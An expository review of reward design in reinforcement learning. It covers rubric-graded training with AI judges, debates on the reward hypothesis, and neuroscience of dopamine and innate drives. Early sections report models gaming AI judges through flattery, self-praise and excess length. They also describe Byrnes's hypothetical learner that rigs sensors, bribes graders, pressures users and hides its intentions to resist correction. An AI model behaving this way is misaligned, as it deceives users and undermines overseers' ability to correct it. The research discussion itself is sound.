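For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers now often write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A second language model, the AI judge, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. People can read and correct a rubric more easily than the parameters of a reward model, but the reward still depends on a learned model's judgement.

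Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-weight model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, they had the cheap judge and a stronger, much more expensive one grade the model on a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, so strictness alone doesn't explain these declines.

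A better judge removes much of this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that a model newly satisfied according to its training judge, and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Both judges made similar mistakes, most often accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

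The rubrics also had gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with the strong judge, graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A perfect judge would not have fixed this, because the rubric it applied would still have been incomplete. *Autorubric* (2026) similarly reports that its model improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria remained unresolved. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the ways models exploit AI judges.

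Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would earn a reward every time. In the science run, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 18.0 or 16.4. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. The two approaches could be combined, but leaving out criteria on its own doesn't prevent most of the decline.

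### Rewards from the world

Human judgement can also be too narrow. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that if raters judge a learner's actions before seeing the results, the learner can't discover strategies the raters fail to appreciate. TD-Gammon's play supports this argument, since it preferred opening moves that most backgammon experts of the 1980s would have marked down.

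They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. A learner that designs materials could be rewarded for the materials' measured strength, and a language tutor could be rewarded for the student's exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty is measuring a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is predicting one.

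A single measurement would rarely capture what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines several. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might calculate a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. The learner can train on the calculated reward all day, while the user only occasionally corrects how the network combines the measurements. The design resembles an outer loop whose objective is the user's satisfaction.

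In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes objects that a sufficiently capable learner would find ways to score well on all these signals without doing what the user wants. The learner could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, bribe whoever marks the Spanish exam, or, if the user's feedback counts, pressure the user into giving good feedback. Adjusting how the signals are combined doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous when a powerful learner maximizes it.

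With any learned score, the harder a learner searches for high values, the more likely it is to find cases where the score is wrong. Gao's experiments show a harmless version of this, in which the search only chose among a language model's answers.

Byrnes challenges others to write down a reward so that he can show how to exploit it, but he has not proved that every possible reward fails. He thinks a solution probably exists, perhaps in a reward that reads the learner's internal state. His most extreme examples assume a learner with a great deal of power over people. The rubric experiments show that a learner can exploit a reward without such power, but not how much worse the exploitation would get with it.

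### What the replies cover

One response is to keep updating the reward model during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, an agent trained to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on forever. Comparisons collected throughout training let people penalize such behaviour when it appears.

Gao and colleagues estimated that if the policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score under reinforcement learning rises by βd log k. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 20, the score is 2.0 with one reward model and 10.3 with four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, which the researchers had not tested.

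Updating the learned reward only corrects mistakes that people notice in time. In an experiment Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand learned to only appear to grasp a ball, and people making more comparisons from the same misleading view would have rewarded it again. Silver suggested on a podcast that an AI producing too many paperclips would change course when people showed distress, though he said an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes replies that a learner that plans well would treat such corrections as an obstacle and might hide its intentions or manipulate the signals of distress.

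Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, usually by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao's experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving too far but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk, since a small, well-chosen change in a policy can greatly alter what it does. A strict limit would also prevent much of what Silver and Sutton hope for, because strategies no person would think of are likely to be far from the starting policy.

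The third reply is that language models trained on human feedback have mostly behaved mildly. Byrnes accepted this in 2025 as some evidence about the models of that time. He thinks they did so because they got most of their behaviour from predicting human text, and training on rewards changed it comparatively little. The learners Silver and Sutton describe would get far more of their behaviour from rewards, so the mildness of language models is weak evidence about them. Byrnes already saw a small but growing amount of bad behaviour in language models as developers trained them more heavily on rewards.

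A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build more capable systems. Byrnes expected them to keep fixing flagrant lying and cheating, but worried that these fixes would remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem.

Learned rewards let people ask for things they can recognize but not define. These rewards work well when a system starts from reasonable behaviour, changes a little, and gets new judgements before it changes more. A fitness assistant that suggests walks and asks each week how the user feels could work this way. But an agent that has five years to raise someone's Spanish score, and is free to earn money and hire people, would soon do things that nobody had judged.

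## Can a single number express every goal?

A reward function gives one number at each step, whether a person writes it, a search finds it or a network learns it from human judgements. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of these numbers over time.

"Reward is enough", which Sutton wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in 2021, proposes a bolder claim, that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce abilities including perception, language, social skill and general intelligence. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a simple reward might produce every ability even if some goals cannot be expressed as a reward.

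### From pebbles to general intelligence

Silver and colleagues describe a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to store them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. It needs no separate reward for perception or memory. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would also need language to predict a mess from conversation, and social skill to get children to make less of it.

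"Reward Is Enough" suggests that the choice of reward matters little. Suppose a learner gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to drive vehicles, persuade people to help, set up a company and learn how tides move pebbles.

Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero. Researchers had treated openings, shape and endgames in Go as separate problems, and AlphaZero became skilled at all of them through a reward for winning. But Go is a simpler environment than a crowded beach, and Silver and colleagues call their wider claim a conjecture. They do not guarantee how much experience a learner would need.

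Even if "Reward is Enough" is right that maximizing a simple reward can produce intelligence, the reward hypothesis still matters. The paper's pebble collector could build a company that strips beaches of round stones. That would take many abilities, but nobody wanted the result. The designer still has to find a reward that expresses the right goal.

### Two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot goes down two corridors in turn and can keep to the left or right in each. Its designer wants it to keep to the same side in both, but doesn't mind which.

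Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Let keeping left earn a in the first corridor and c in the second, and keeping right earn b and d:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | a + c |
| Right, right | Yes | b + d |
| Left, right | No | a + d |
| Right, left | No | b + c |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two mixtures. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return, both mixtures must earn it too. The designer can't even make both acceptable policies slightly better than both mixtures, because the two sums would then differ.

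The same thing happens in larger problems, because a Markov reward determines the best actions separately for each state. If left and right are both best actions in every state, any policy that chooses between them in each state is also a best policy.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of steps. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Another has two states and requires a different action in each, the opposite of the corridor example. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies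 differed more from one another.

The corridor problem has two easy solutions. The designer can choose a side, such as the left, and reward the robot for keeping to it. The only loss is that the robot no longer chooses the side. Alternatively, the reward can depend on history, so that it is 1 in the second corridor if the robot is on the same side as in the first. Adding the robot's earlier side to the state makes this reward Markov again, so what a Markov reward can express depends on what the designer includes in the state.

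### Which preferences have a reward?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from a designer's preferences. The designer compares prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible histories with a probability for each. They proved that a Markov reward matches these preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

1. Completeness: the designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
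2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

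The first four are the standard conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory. When they hold, every history h has a utility u(h), and the designer prefers whichever prospect has the higher average utility. A reward that may depend on history is then easy to define as the change in utility at each step:

r = u(history with the new step) − u(history before it)

As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The fifth condition is needed only for a Markov reward. It lets the designer calculate utility one step at a time:

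u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Under this formula, an earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. The corridor task requires a reversal, because the better direction in the second corridor is whichever one was taken in the first.

Some goals fail the other conditions, and taking history into account doesn't help with those. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent goals that someone considers incomparable, because they violate completeness. A designer who thinks no delivery is worth any risk to life violates continuity, because no gamble between a delivery and a death is exactly as good to them as keeping the robot in the dock. A designer who meant this would never let the robot out, so a very large penalty for a death is probably closer to what most people want.

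*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but questions whether it covers every kind of goal-directed behaviour. It distinguishes a terminal goal that operates across generations from the goals that serve it within an organism's lifetime, such as keeping a bacterium's acidity steady. It argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense from the one the reward hypothesis was meant to capture.

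### Risk, limits and the way back

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined three kinds of task that engineers might want. They required a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy.

Markov rewards cannot express some attitudes to risk in every environment. For example, a cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Maximizing the average square root of the return gives this preference, since the certain return scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank every possible sequence of steps alike can differ in their returns only by a positive multiple and a constant. Therefore, no Markov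 reward can have returns equal to the square root of another's in every environment.

This limit disappears if the reward can depend on history. For example, the reward can be the change in the square root of the running total, so that going from 9 to 16 gives a reward of 4 − 3 = 1. Silver and colleagues list risk-averse goals among those that a reward can represent. This is compatible with the theorem because they allow the environment to calculate rewards from the whole history.

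A penalty on variance is harder to express as a reward. Bowling and colleagues describe a learner that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses another 0 or 1. A designer who strongly dislikes variance wants it to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends on both numbers can teach this. In general, though, variance measures the spread across all possible outcomes, and a reward calculated from one outcome can't reproduce it.

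Another kind of task has several objectives. Suppose each day is an episode, and the delivery robot can take a fast route, on which it delivers 9 parcels and scuffs 2 walls, or a careful route, on which it delivers 3 parcels and scuffs none. The designer wants as many parcels delivered as possible with at most one scuff per day on average. The best policy takes each route with probability ½, for an average of 6 parcels and 1 scuff per day.

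If each parcel adds 1 to the reward and each scuff subtracts λ, the fast route earns 9 − 2λ and the careful route earns 3. The robot should always go fast if λ is below 3 and always be careful if λ is above 3. At exactly 3, every mixture of the two earns the same. No choice of λ makes the half-and-half policy better than every other policy.

Skalse and Abate proved that if any Markov reward expresses a ranking based on several rewards, a weighted sum of those rewards does too. A single Markov reward can therefore express almost no limits, strict priorities or rules such as "maximize whichever objective is doing worst". They compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who derived a weighted sum of people's utilities from conditions on a group's preferences.

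Letting the reward depend on history doesn't help with the scuff limit, because the half-and-half policy always earns the average of what the two routes earn. The limit violates independence because the careful route is better than the fast one, yet a coin flip between them is better than the careful route alone. A limit on the actual count would be different, because if an episode lasted a month, a reward with memory could impose a large penalty for the 31st scuff.

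The third kind of task concerns what the learner could do. For example, a robot told to "always be able to return to the start" never has to go back. Skalse and Abate proved that any such task has a suitable reward in a given environment, but generally no single reward works in all environments. To write one for a particular building, the designer would have to work out every place from which the robot can return. Memory alone doesn't solve this either. A door might lock silently behind the robot in one building and stay open in another. If the robot never tries the door, its history is the same in both buildings, even though it can return in only one.

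These limits apply to rewards, and a learner with a different kind of objective can avoid them. Researchers already have algorithms for objectives that involve constraints, strict priorities or risk. For many combinations of objectives, Skalse and Abate suggest estimating each return separately and adjusting the policy to improve the combination directly.

Skalse and Abate titled an earlier version of their work *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, whereas Bowling and colleagues treat goals that break the five conditions as outside the hypothesis. An engineer who has promised a customer at most one scuff a day on average has that goal whether or not the hypothesis covers it, so Skalse and Abate's reading is more useful in practice.

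### Is reward enough?

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replies to Silver and colleagues by arguing for vector rewards, which give the learner a separate number for each objective, such as parcels and scuffs. The learner then needs a rule for combining the numbers. If the rule is a weighted sum, a single reward works just as well, but if the rule sets a limit on one objective or gives one strict priority, the vector can express more. Separate numbers also make it easier to change the scuff limit later. This is a stronger objection to the reward hypothesis than to the claim about abilities, because a pebble collector would need to see pebbles whether it received one number or two.

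Steven Byrnes objects in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that Silver and colleagues fail to separate evolution from learning within a lifetime. If reward means reproductive success, their claim is trivial, because few people doubt that selection for it produced eyes and language. If reward means the signal a brain generates during life, he considers the claim mostly false, because brains also learn by predicting what they will sense, some of their circuits seem not to learn at all, and different parts of a brain can have different rewards, as in songbirds.

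Byrnes shows what could go wrong with a single signal by imagining a camper called Ned, whose whole brain changes after each bad event to make that event less likely. Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to recognize a spider.

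How serious this problem is depends on what triggers the bad signal. If only a bite triggers it, a man who can't see spiders will be bitten more often, and further learning should correct the mistake. If the sight of a spider triggers it, not seeing spiders actually increases his return. Training perception on accuracy avoids the problem in both cases.

Silver and colleagues could reply that a system with several learning signals is still a reinforcement learner. They allow a learner to predict observations, build a model of its surroundings and train on an internal reward that differs from the design goal. Byrnes anticipates this reply and doesn't object to it, except that he didn't get that impression from the article or its title. But the reply makes the claim less useful to engineers. They could still judge the whole system by how well it maximizes one reward, but they could no longer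 conclude that one reward is enough to train every part. Language models, for instance, learn most of their language in pretraining, before they receive any reward.

Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, argues that Silver and colleagues defend their claim one ability at a time, and no such list can cover every ability. He proposes a harder test, which is whether a program can learn to design reinforcement learners. If reward can teach a program chess, it should also teach a program to design chess learners, then to design designers of chess learners, and so on. The reward would have to measure how good the new learners are, or the program could get more reward by producing many simple ones. DeepMind's DiscoRL took one step in this direction by finding a learning rule through scoring learners on their returns, but people designed the search.

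### Rewards that exist but nobody can write

A proof that a reward exists may be little help to a designer. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs a reward function for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. To write this reward for Go, the designer would already have to know the right move in every position.

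Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a Markov reward for a task or determines that none exists. They tried it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the learner slipped sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A learner trained with the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, behaved slightly differently, but one trained with the constructed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy.

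The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and of the acceptable policies, which designers of real robots rarely have. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

Most of the failures that engineers report probably occur because the engineers didn't write a suitable reward, although one exists, as in Booth's hunger and thirst game. Deciding how many parcels should offset a scuffed wall is similarly hard, even for someone who is sure that a suitable number exists.

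Learning the reward from human comparisons avoids having to set reward values by hand, but Skalse and Abate point out that most such methods fit a Markov reward. If people compared clips of the robot in the two corridors, a reward model that scored each step separately and added up the scores could never match their choices, however many clips they judged. It would help to include the side the robot took in the first corridor in the model's input.

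## How do brains generate rewards?

Animals also learn by trial and error, but nobody writes their reward functions. A brain has to produce its own learning signals from the body's state and sensory input. Neuroscientists understand how the brain uses these signals much better than how it produces them.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. In the 1980s and 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect a drop of juice after a signal such as a light. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training they fired in response to the signal instead of the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped when the juice was due.

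In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that this is the pattern of a TD error, the reward just received plus the next prediction minus the old one. If a drop of juice is worth 1 and there is no discount, the errors are:

| Event | Reward | Next prediction | Old prediction | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signal, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
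| Juice after the signal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice after the signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Dopamine is not the reward itself, because a fully expected reward produces no dopamine burst. The theory takes the rewards in the second column of the table as given. The experimenters knew that a thirsty monkey wants juice, so they could treat juice as a reward without knowing why the monkey's brain does. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out that such models explain how animals learn from reward but do not explain how the brain constructs it.

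### Many errors at once

TD-Gammon computed one prediction error after each move, whereas a brain seems to compute many in parallel. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how optimistic their predictions are. Suppose a mouse gets either 0 or 10 drops of water, equally often. If a neuron's prediction adjusts equally to positive and negative errors, it settles at the average, 5. If positive errors get three times the weight, it settles at 7.5, where an upward error of 2.5 with triple weight balances a downward error of 7.5. If negative errors get three times the weight, it settles at 2.5. A delivery of 6 drops then produces a negative error in the neuron that predicts 7.5 and positive errors in the other two. Together the neurons represent the range of possible outcomes as well as the average.

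Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 extended this to time. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* found that dopamine neurons discount delayed rewards at different rates, and *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* found that they jointly carry information about the size and timing of future rewards. A single discount rate can't separate size from timing. If a neuron multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each second of delay, a reward of 1 in three seconds has about the same value as a reward of 0.73 now. A second neuron that multiplies by 0.5 gives them values of 0.13 and 0.73, so the two neurons' responses together distinguish the rewards.

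All these neurons could still be learning about one kind of reward, but fruit flies provide a hint that brains use several. Adam Marblestone, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, writes in an essay for *Asterisk* magazine that the fly brain has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. They respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and outside cues, and each kind sends its signal to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations.

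Some researchers dispute that dopamine signals a prediction error. Kent Berridge and his colleagues argue that it gives a cue or goal "incentive salience", making it attractive at the moment of choice. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still show the facial reactions of enjoying sugar, but they make no effort to get it. In 2022, Vijay Namboodiri's group proposed that dopamine helps an animal look back from an important event to find its cause, instead of predicting forwards. Other researchers link dopamine to movement. These accounts differ on what dopamine does once something matters to the animal, but they all still need an explanation of why food matters and a flash of light by itself doesn't.

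### Why food is worth less after a meal

Keramati and Gutkin start from the body. An animal has to keep quantities such as blood sugar, water and temperature close to a set point. They define its drive, D, as a distance from that point:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants. If an outcome changes the body's state from H to H + K, its reward is the fall in drive:

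r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4, m = 2 and only one quantity, the drive is the square of the shortfall. The same meal of 2 units then earns different rewards:

| Shortfall before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units (hungry) | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 units (recently fed) | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 units (full) | 0 | 4 | −4 |

If n and m were equal, the drive would equal the shortfall, and the meal would be worth 2 to both the hungry animal and the recently fed one. Keramati and Gutkin chose n > m > 1 partly because food was already known to be worth more to a hungry animal, so reproducing that result doesn't confirm the theory.

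The same choice means that one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose the recently fed animal is also 10 units short of water. Its drive falls from √(3⁴ + 10⁴) = 100.40 before the meal to √(1⁴ + 10⁴) = 100.00 afterwards, so the meal's reward is 0.4 instead of 8. Real animals show a similar effect. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

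Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal that maximizes this reward keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it discounts the future. In discrete steps, the proof is one line of algebra:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the policy with the highest return is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the total reward depends only on the first and last states. An animal that nearly starved and then recovered would receive the same total as one that ate every day.

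Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a meal will reduce its drive, because digestion is too slow to wait for, and computes the reward from that estimate. This explains an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, though both satisfied thirst equally well. It also explains why animals work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Sweeteners make the estimate wrong, however, and the proof of stability holds only if the estimate is right on average.

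Animals also learn to correct a disturbance before it happens. In another experiment, a cue preceded a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, a learner rewarded for reducing its drive learned the same early response.

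Homeostatic reinforcement theory was tested mostly by simulating existing experiments. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt, which produces dopamine responses that depend on how much the body needs it. The theory is less helpful for explaining play, shame or pride, because nobody has identified a quantity in the blood that they restore.

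### Learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain contains a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts life knowing almost nothing and builds skills, plans and a model of the world. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly innate, and it produces reflexes and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

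Marblestone describes these signals as intermediate rewards. An animal can't learn from dying or failing to mate, so evolution had to reward things that tend to help it survive and reproduce, such as warmth, exploration and attention to faces. The steering subsystem needs its own senses to produce these signals, including the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that detects motion, threats and face-like patterns before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

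The best anatomical evidence comes from recent atlases that sort the neurons of the mouse brain by the genes they use. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint, reviews the results. In these atlases, the most types are deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Researchers had expected the greatest variety in the cortex, which one estimate gave as many as 1,000 cell types. Different parts of the cortex contain much the same types, even when one handles vision and another language.

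We would expect this arrangement if the cortex runs a general learning method and the deeper regions contain many separate innate rules. But cell types alone don't show that those rules produce rewards. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, which requires a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. That circuit would need specialized cells even if it played no part in learning.

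Experiments on particular cells give more direct evidence. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus in human patients has produced despair and shame.

Marblestone points to two circuits for social behaviour in the mouse hypothalamus. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons involved in loneliness, an unpleasant state that makes an isolated mouse seek company and interact more when it finds some. This resembles hunger, but for contact instead of food. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found different neurons that control mating by combining the animal's level of drive with social contact.

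The two subsystems are not completely separate. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social rank can all change the strength of innate drives. They also stress that even the earliest vertebrates had both kinds of structure, as do flies, so the steering subsystem is not a primitive brain beneath a modern one.

Innate rules can also go out of date. Caribou migrate when the days reach a certain length, while the plants they eat grow when it is warm enough. As the climate has warmed, the plants' growth has shifted but the migration hasn't.

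### How much could a genome specify?

A human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each can be one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing even one bit per connection would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch a genomic bottleneck. The genome can't list every connection in an adult brain, but it can contain rules for growing connections and changing them with experience.

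Repeating an existing design takes very little extra information. Chen and Macosko note that the human cortex doubled in size compared with the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years. The cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more, so the cortex grew by adding copies of the same design and didn't need a new one.

Innate rewards would also take up little of the genome. A thousand rules of 10,000 bits each would fill less than 0.2% of it. Nobody knows how many bits real reward circuits need, and most of the genome's useful information is needed to build the rest of the body. Still, the calculation suggests that the genome has room for a reward function longer than a line of code.

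A more serious problem is that a genome can't refer to a learned concept. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. Scientists are too recent for evolution to have shaped a specific response to them, and even with unlimited storage, a genome couldn't specify which neurons should trigger the shame, because experience determines which neurons represent "scientist" in a particular brain.

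### The spider behind your back

A similar problem arises with a spider you can't see. Suppose an innate circuit in the brainstem triggers alarm at the sight of small, dark, scuttling things. If a friend says there is a spider on the wall behind you, you may feel alarmed even though you haven't seen anything the circuit responds to.

Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls thought assessors, learn to predict the innate reaction. Each receives input from many neurons in the cortex and adjusts its connections whenever its prediction differs from what the steering subsystem does.

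In this invented example, an assessor has three inputs, one each for thoughts of a spider, a kitchen and a garden. An input is active while the person is having that thought. The assessor's prediction is the sum of the weights on the active inputs. After each event, the weight on each active input changes by half the prediction error.

| Event | Alarm | Prediction | Spider weight after | Kitchen weight after | Garden weight after |
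|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a spider in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| In the kitchen, no spider | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sees a spider in the garden | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In the garden, no spider | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

If someone in an office now mentions a spider behind the person's chair, the thought of a spider produces a prediction of 0.75, even though the innate detector has not been triggered. The steering subsystem can respond to that prediction with a faster heartbeat or a negative reward. It doesn't need a concept of spiders, because it receives only a prediction of one of its own reactions.

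However, the steering subsystem can't always rely on the prediction. If a predicted alarm counted as a real one, every false alarm would count as correct, and the assessor would never unlearn it. At some point the innate detector has to override the prediction, for instance when the person turns round and sees an empty wall.

A learned critic predicts a single quantity, the return. Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of assessors, each predicting a different innate signal, such as goosebumps, crying or fleeing. One of them would predict how good or bad a thought is overall.

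He applies the same idea to laughter. A baby laughs when an innate circuit detects slight signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation, as in tickling or peekaboo. An assessor that learns to predict this reaction could gradually extend it to jokes and social awkwardness, which the innate circuit can't recognize.

This is still a hypothesis. Marblestone, who supports it, says its details are far from validated and that testing it properly would require large brain-mapping projects. Part of the idea works in a computer model. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman showed that a program with a built-in detector for one thing moving another could use it to learn what hands look like. The program then used the locations of hands, together with a face detector, to learn which way people were looking.

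The theory does make testable predictions. Byrnes expects most assessors to be in the striatum and nearby regions. If he is right, different groups of cells there should receive different training signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Blocking one of these signals while an animal learns should prevent it from learning to react to a new warning cue, but leave its innate reaction to the threat intact. If the learned reaction developed normally, that would be strong evidence against this version of the theory. The test would be difficult because researchers would first have to find the right signal among many.

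### How a zebra finch grades its own song

A young male zebra finch copies the song of an adult male, called his tutor, without needing food or praise for getting it right. He usually memorizes the song by about 35 days of age, practises it with a lot of variation, and settles on a stable version at about 90 days. His brain therefore has to reward progress towards a song that could not have been in his genome.

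Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, recorded from 26 birds that had already learned their songs. They played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over a chosen syllable in a little under half of its renditions, so that the bird heard itself make a mistake. Of the 125 neurons they recorded in the area that contains the dopamine cells, 17 responded. The firing of these neurons fell by 75% on average after a distorted syllable, and rose by 77% after a clean one, at the moment the distortion would have come.

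The rise was larger when the bird had less reason to expect success, as with the monkeys and the juice. In a second test, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. A clean rendition raised firing by 67% for the first syllable and by 22% for the second.

When the same birds were silent, their neurons didn't respond differently to recordings of distorted and clean song. The distorted sound was bad only when it replaced what the bird was trying to sing. The distortions also didn't change the birds' measured movements, so the signal wasn't a by-product of flinching.

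Gadagkar's laboratory then studied natural mistakes. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) followed six young male birds from day 61 to day 100 and measured dopamine in Area X, a song region of the striatum. They judged each rendition of a syllable by how close it was to the bird's eventual adult version, compared with the previous 11 renditions. Dopamine rose after the best 10% of renditions for 24 of 25 syllables and fell after the worst 10% for all 25.

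The dopamine also predicted how the song would change. In each block of 150 renditions, Kasdin and colleagues found the change in sound most closely associated with higher dopamine. Over the next several hundred renditions, the song tended to change in that direction.

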